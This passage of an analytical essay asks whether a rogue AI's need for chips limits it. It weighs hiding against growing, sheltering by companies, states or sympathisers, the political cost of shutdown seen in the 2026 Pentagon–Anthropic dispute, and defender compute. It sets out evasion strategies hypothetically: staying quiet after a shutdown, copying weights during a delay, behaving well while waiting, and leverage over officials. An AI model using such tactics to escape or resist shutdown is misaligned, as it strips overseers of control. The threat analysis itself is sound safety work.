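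The decision to shut down a rogue AI would be hardest for its host if the AI were operating inside a service that millions of people paid for and the host couldn't tell the rogue instances from the others. The host would know exactly where the hardware was, but it would have to cut off all those customers to be sure of stopping the AI. A cloud company that found a rogue AI in a rented account would face a much easier decision, since it would lose only one customer.

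## Whether survival would turn into power

Some hosts would lose far more than others by switching off a rogue AI. A third position on compute dependence is therefore that needing chips is a serious handicap for an AI in hiding but a small one for an AI whose host wants it running.

Some people who expect a hidden AI to barely survive at the fringes of society worry far more about AIs that subvert important institutions from inside. While the escaped AI struggled to pay for the computers it ran on, companies and governments would be giving millions of other AIs sensitive work, such as developing the next models, and all the chips they needed to do it. Karnofsky is on the opposite side of the debate but reaches a similar view. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he expects hostile AIs to look for an "AI headquarters", a property they control where they can safely run servers and factories,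 do research and build military equipment.

An AI with secure hardware would still have to turn it into power, which comes in degrees. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three things that AIs could do to people. They could dominate people by exercising illegitimate power over them, incapacitate them by taking away their ability to find food and shelter and build a decent life, or disenfranchise humanity by leaving people with no influence over how civilisation develops. A gang that controls a neighbourhood dominates its residents, and a civil war can incapacitate much of a country. But no human group could disenfranchise humanity, because its own members would still influence how civilisation develops.

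Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AIs to have extreme power, and he thinks the case for expecting them to have that much is speculative. An AI that ran one town through bribes and threats would have achieved as much as most gangs ever do, but it would still be far from controlling a country.

### Hiding or growing

An AI that grows gets more work done but becomes easier to notice. The table uses the earlier estimate that 16 H100 chips can run 28 instances of a 1 TB model.

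| Instances | Human group of about that size | H100 chips | Power | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | A small terrorist cell | 16 | 25 kW | $800,000 |
| 10,000 | One of the 30 largest of Jones and Libicki's 648 groups | 5,700 | 9 MW | $290 million |
| 175,000 | All of Mexico's cartels in 2022 | 100,000 | 160 MW | $5 billion |

An AI with as many instances as the cartels have members would need either a very large data centre or more than 6,000 hiding places.

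How much an AI gains by growing depends on how quickly the risk of discovery rises with its size. Suppose it runs *S* instances and its opponents discover it at an average rate of *kS*<sup>*a*</sup> per month, where *k* and *a* are constants. It then lasts 1/(*kS*<sup>*a*</sup>) months on average, and the work it can expect to do in that time, measured in instance-months, is

$$W = S \times \frac{1}{kS^{a}} = \frac{S^{1-a}}{k}$$

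If *a* is 1, ten times as many instances mean ten times the risk, and the AI does the same total amount of work on average whatever its size. With 28 instances and a 2% monthly risk, it would last 50 months on average and do 1,400 instance-months of work. With 280 instances and a 20% monthly risk, it would last five months on average and do the same amount.

The value of *a* could be 1.5 if large orders attract checks that small ones escape. The AI with 280 instances would then do only about 440 instance-months of work before its opponents find it. It would do about 4,400 if *a* is 0.5, which could happen if one front company can cover for a thousand chips as easily as a hundred. Nobody has measured *a* for a rogue AI. Chip smuggling into China suggests that large orders do attract attention, but that the chips may get through anyway.

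The total is also a poor measure of power, because some projects need a lot of work in a short time. A project that would occupy 10,000 instances for a year would take 28 instances more than 350 years, too long for the result to matter. An AI that wants power therefore has to grow at some point, and it is easiest to find while it is growing.

Insurgents face a similar choice between staying underground and holding territory. A movement that holds a province can tax it, train recruits there and treat its wounded, but the army then knows where to attack. Islamic State governed millions of people in Iraq and Syria at its peak. It lost the last of that territory in 2019, and its surviving fighters went back to ambushes and bombings.

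A rogue AI would find that retreat harder. Fighters who lose a town can leave with their rifles, but an AI that loses a data centre loses the chips, even if it has already sent its weights elsewhere. It would have to start again at whatever size its remaining hardware allowed.

A rogue AI would not have to choose between growing and staying hidden if its host were satisfied with it. Karnofsky expects humans to do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, because it is profitable, while secretly hostile AIs mostly behave well and wait. Such an AI could grow from 28 instances to 175,000 without hiding any chips, since its host would buy them openly. It would have to hide only its intentions, though the host might still replace it with a newer model.

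### An AI headquarters

Karnofsky suggests several ways AIs might get their own headquarters. They might have human allies buy property, or they might threaten political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs. If they already operated a country's drones and other weapons, they could defend some territory directly. They could also combine these methods, for instance by deceiving a company long enough to recruit a few important allies and then using those allies to gain control over people who command soldiers.

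Once they had a headquarters, the AIs would use it to make money, buy more compute and build more factories. They might also help manufacture robots with hidden back doors that would let the AIs take control later. Karnofsky thinks outsiders could see that these AIs wanted autonomy and were doing some unethical things, but might still be unsure how serious the threat was.

That uncertainty is the most believable part of the account. Governments often tolerate an armed group or a corrupt company for years because no single offence seems worth a war or an economic crisis. They might also tolerate a human-level AI that broke the law about as often as an aggressive business does.

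The comparison with small countries that others hesitate to attack is weaker. Those countries usually have allies, recognised borders and a population that an attacker would have to kill or govern. An AI headquarters would contain many servers but only a few human helpers, so bombing it would kill far fewer people. It would also need replacement parts from outside and, unless it had its own power station and fuel, a connection to an outside power grid. Opponents could cut off these supplies without using force. The AIs would therefore need a way to retaliate, such as advanced weapons or control of systems their opponents depended on, and an AI with only human abilities might take years to acquire either.

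A headquarters would also give the AIs something to lose. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter or threaten. That could be true of an AI scattered across rented servers, since its opponents wouldn't know what to attack, but an AI with all its factories in one valley could be threatened in much the same way as a government.

The two sides might then settle for an arrangement that neither likes. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith briefly considers humans sharing power with an AI they can't remove, or confining its influence to a limited area. He thinks things would probably be dire by then. He also doubts that such an arrangement would last, because an AI with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power, and would have chances to do so as long as it existed. Some insurgents have accepted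 seats in a parliament and kept the peace, but an AI would have less reason to give up the struggle than they did, because they could expect to grow old and their followers could go home to other lives.

### What a company would protect

A company might keep running an AI it had reason to distrust if the AI made money. Carlsmith points out that a system can be profitable now even if it will seek power later, and that managers may expect to contain any trouble. The company would get most of the profit while most of the risk fell on everyone else. He compares this to carbon emissions, which mainly harm people other than the emitter.

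But a dangerous product can be expensive for the company that sells it. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Managers would also have to live in whatever world a rogue AI created. These are good reasons to stop an AI that has plainly turned hostile, as OpenAI eventually stopped the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. They are less likely to persuade a company when the evidence is ambiguous and it would lose customers to a competitor by shutting the AI down.

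A company that shelters an AI is more like a bank that launders money for a cartel than like a foreign sponsor, because it has a registered address and directors who can go to prison. Its lawyers and lobbyists could delay an order to shut the AI down, and the AI could help them write their arguments, but few companies could hold out against a determined government in their own country. The protection a company can give therefore depends on how much its government tolerates.

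### What a state would protect

A state that shelters a rogue AI can use soldiers to back up its refusal to give the AI up, and it writes the laws that apply to the data centre. Human groups have gained a great deal from this kind of help, as al-Qaeda's leaders did in Pakistan, and have suffered badly without it, as the FMLN did after losing Soviet support. In return, a rogue AI might offer a government cheap expertise, stolen secrets or help against its enemies.

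A rogue AI wouldn't need a rich host government to survive. A hundred sets of 16 chips would run 2,800 instances, cost about $80 million and use 2.5 megawatts, which most governments could manage if they could get the chips. That many instances could do useful work for a ministry but would hardly be enough to take on the rest of the world, so an AI that sought power would need a host with far more compute. Most of the world's compute is in the United States, and few of the other countries with a lot of it would want to be known for sheltering an AI that everyone else was hunting.

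A host government could also remove an AI more easily than it could expel an armed group. By 1970, Palestinian guerrillas based in Jordan had become strong enough to challenge the king, and his army took until the following year to drive them out. A government that lost patience with a rogue AI could turn off its electricity. The AI would still depend on compute after finding a host, and this would give the host a kind of control that few sponsors have had over insurgents.

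The AI would have every reason to weaken the host government's hold over it. It could keep copies in another country, collect compromising information about ministers, or take over so much of the government's work that officials were afraid to remove it. Until it succeeded, its dependence on the host for compute would remain a large handicap, though one the host had chosen not to exploit. After that, the host would no longer be free to change its mind, and the dependence would matter little.

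### What sympathisers could do

Some people might protect an AI because they felt sorry for it, admired it or believed it deserved rights. They could help it the way villagers hide insurgents or emigrants send them money. A thousand people giving $800 each could buy one set of 16 chips, and the electricity would cost each of them about $22 a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. That would keep 28 instances running as long as nobody informed on the group, but the secret would be hard to keep among a thousand people.

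Sympathisers could do more as voters and customers. Carlsmith expects AIs that want more influence to have an incentive to appeal to people's ethical concerns about how to treat them, whether or not those concerns are justified, and he thinks some would be. That makes these appeals hard for a government to dismiss, and people who sincerely campaign to save an AI could still help it gain power. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users who were attached to it protested without success. If an AI had tens of millions of such users, a politician might hesitate to shut it down.

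### Whether people could afford to switch it off

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the simple argument for an off switch assumes people can use it without creating a greater hazard. If the economy relies on an AI, everyone may know where its machines are and still fear the consequences of shutting them down.

The AI systems that are technically easiest to shut down may be the hardest to shut down politically. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes systems confined to data centres as relatively simple to shut down, and those spread widely across personal computers as much harder. But an AI in a data centre is more likely to be running a hospital's records or a bank's payments. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if AI became part of power grids, communications and the financial system, shutting it down might disrupt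 civilisation. It also quotes a bill that would require developers to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when carrying out a full shutdown.

Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain why people might come to rely on an AI they don't trust. He imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees much cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory. The chimpanzees design vaccines and military strategies in exchange for food and entertainment. Everybody knows they would take power if they got the chance. But when a pandemic starts, or a rival country begins using its own chimpanzees, somebody will decide the risk is worth it.

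A dispute in early 2026, which didn't involve a rogue AI, shows that a model people rely on can be hard to remove. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the two sides couldn't agree. According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, the president told most agencies to stop using the company's AI immediately but gave the Pentagon six months because its military platforms already contained the technology.

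Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that replacing a model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining its users takes much longer. The Star's *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that some military users were delaying the switch, others were preparing to go back to Claude once the dispute ended, and recertifying systems could take months.

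Those users had no reason to think Claude was dangerous, and they would presumably have moved faster if they had. Still, six months' notice would give a rogue AI ample time to copy its weights elsewhere, which it could do within hours if it could get past the host's security.

The same dispute also shows the limits of this protection. Within hours of the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to effectively replace it on classified systems, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Someone who gives up one model loses roughly its advantage over the next best, and also faces the disruption of switching. When several companies sell models of similar ability, that may mean only a few difficult months. Reliance on AI in general protects a particular rogue AI only if it has no good substitute, or if people have the same reason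 to distrust all the substitutes. Such shared distrust is quite possible, since developers train their models in similar ways and a flaw in one might appear in others.

Reliance on the disabled systems could also help an AI after a shutdown that seemed to have worked. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says that a surviving rogue AI would probably stay quiet while people were tempted to restore those systems. Replacing the computers and networks would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone, but the paper says this is unlikely to happen unless the damage was already close to existential. A government that had cut off half its payment system to catch an AI would be under pressure to reconnect it within days, before anyone could be sure the AI was gone.

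### Defenders with AI of their own

Even an AI with a secure host would have to overcome everyone who opposed it. Carlsmith stresses that success depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the ability of the AI. Hacking skill, for instance, is less useful against stronger defences. By the time such an AI exists, defenders should have capable AI too. Other misaligned AIs might also compete with it for chips and money.

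He also lists obstacles that more intelligence doesn't remove quickly. Developing a new weapon may take laboratories, workers and physical experiments. A factory that makes advanced chips costs billions of dollars. An AI trying to improve itself may need a lot of compute, and some of its ideas will fail. All of this takes time, and much of it is hard to hide.

Defenders have far more compute in total than a rogue AI, but the amount they use against it matters more. If a hidden AI has 16,000 H100 chips and the world sets aside 1% of its 20 million H100-equivalents to look for it, the defenders have about twelve times as much compute as the AI. If instead a host with 5% of the world's compute gives all of it to the AI, the rest of the world still owns 19 times as much. But if the rest of the world sets aside only 1% of its share, the AI has about five times as much compute as the defenders.

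Few hosts would give the AI all their chips, because they want the chips to earn money, and the defenders could commit more resources once they understood the danger. But a delay in understanding it would be damaging, and a host that insisted its AI was harmless would lengthen the delay.

Defenders might also get less work out of each chip. Carlsmith discusses an "alignment tax", the extra cost or lost ability that comes from making an AI safe to use. If the defenders' AIs did half as much work per chip as the rogue AI, the defenders' twelve-to-one advantage over the hidden AI would shrink to six to one, and the sheltered AI's five-to-one advantage over them would grow to ten to one. If defenders couldn't trust their own AIs at all, extra chips might make things worse.

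An AI's attempts to use its power could also turn people against it. Carlsmith expects serious incidents to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, and he notes that nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in nuclear power use in countries such as the United States. A crackdown can bring insurgents new recruits, but it wouldn't do this for an AI, so the AI would do better to avoid incidents and let its host's customers and lobbyists argue on its behalf. This is another reason to worry about an AI that behaves well for years.

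### Whether a protected AI is still an outlaw

One could fairly object that this changes the subject. The comparison began with an AI outside anyone's control, hunted the way insurgents and criminals are. An AI with a legal owner, an electricity contract and a government behind it is more like a company or a foreign army. Counting such an AI as rogue can make dependence on compute look unimportant just by assuming that someone has agreed to supply the compute.

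The reply is that insurgents with a foreign sponsor are still insurgents if they decide for themselves which war to fight, and an AI with a host is still a rogue if it makes its own decisions. The test is whether the AI stops when its host tells it to. If it only pretends to stop, or has made the host afraid to ask, it is still a rogue. A host may not find out whether its AI will obey until it gives the order.

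An AI could also change position over time. It could escape, hide for a year and then make a deal with a government, or it could begin as a trusted product and gradually stop obeying. Anyone who judges compute dependence only by how an AI would fare in hiding would miss both possibilities.

The objection does show that some of these cases are close to a different problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine attempts to control them, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. An AI that nobody dares to switch off could involve both, and anyone who blames the AI's scheming for a problem caused by the public's dependence will look for the wrong remedy.

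It also limits what we can learn from the history of insurgents and criminals. That history is a reasonable guide to how a small, hunted AI might survive and how police might find it, but a much weaker guide to dealing with an AI that has a powerful and willing host, where the task is to make the host give the AI up. Governments' attempts to make other states abandon a weapons programme or hand over a fugitive are more relevant, and these have sometimes taken decades and sometimes failed.
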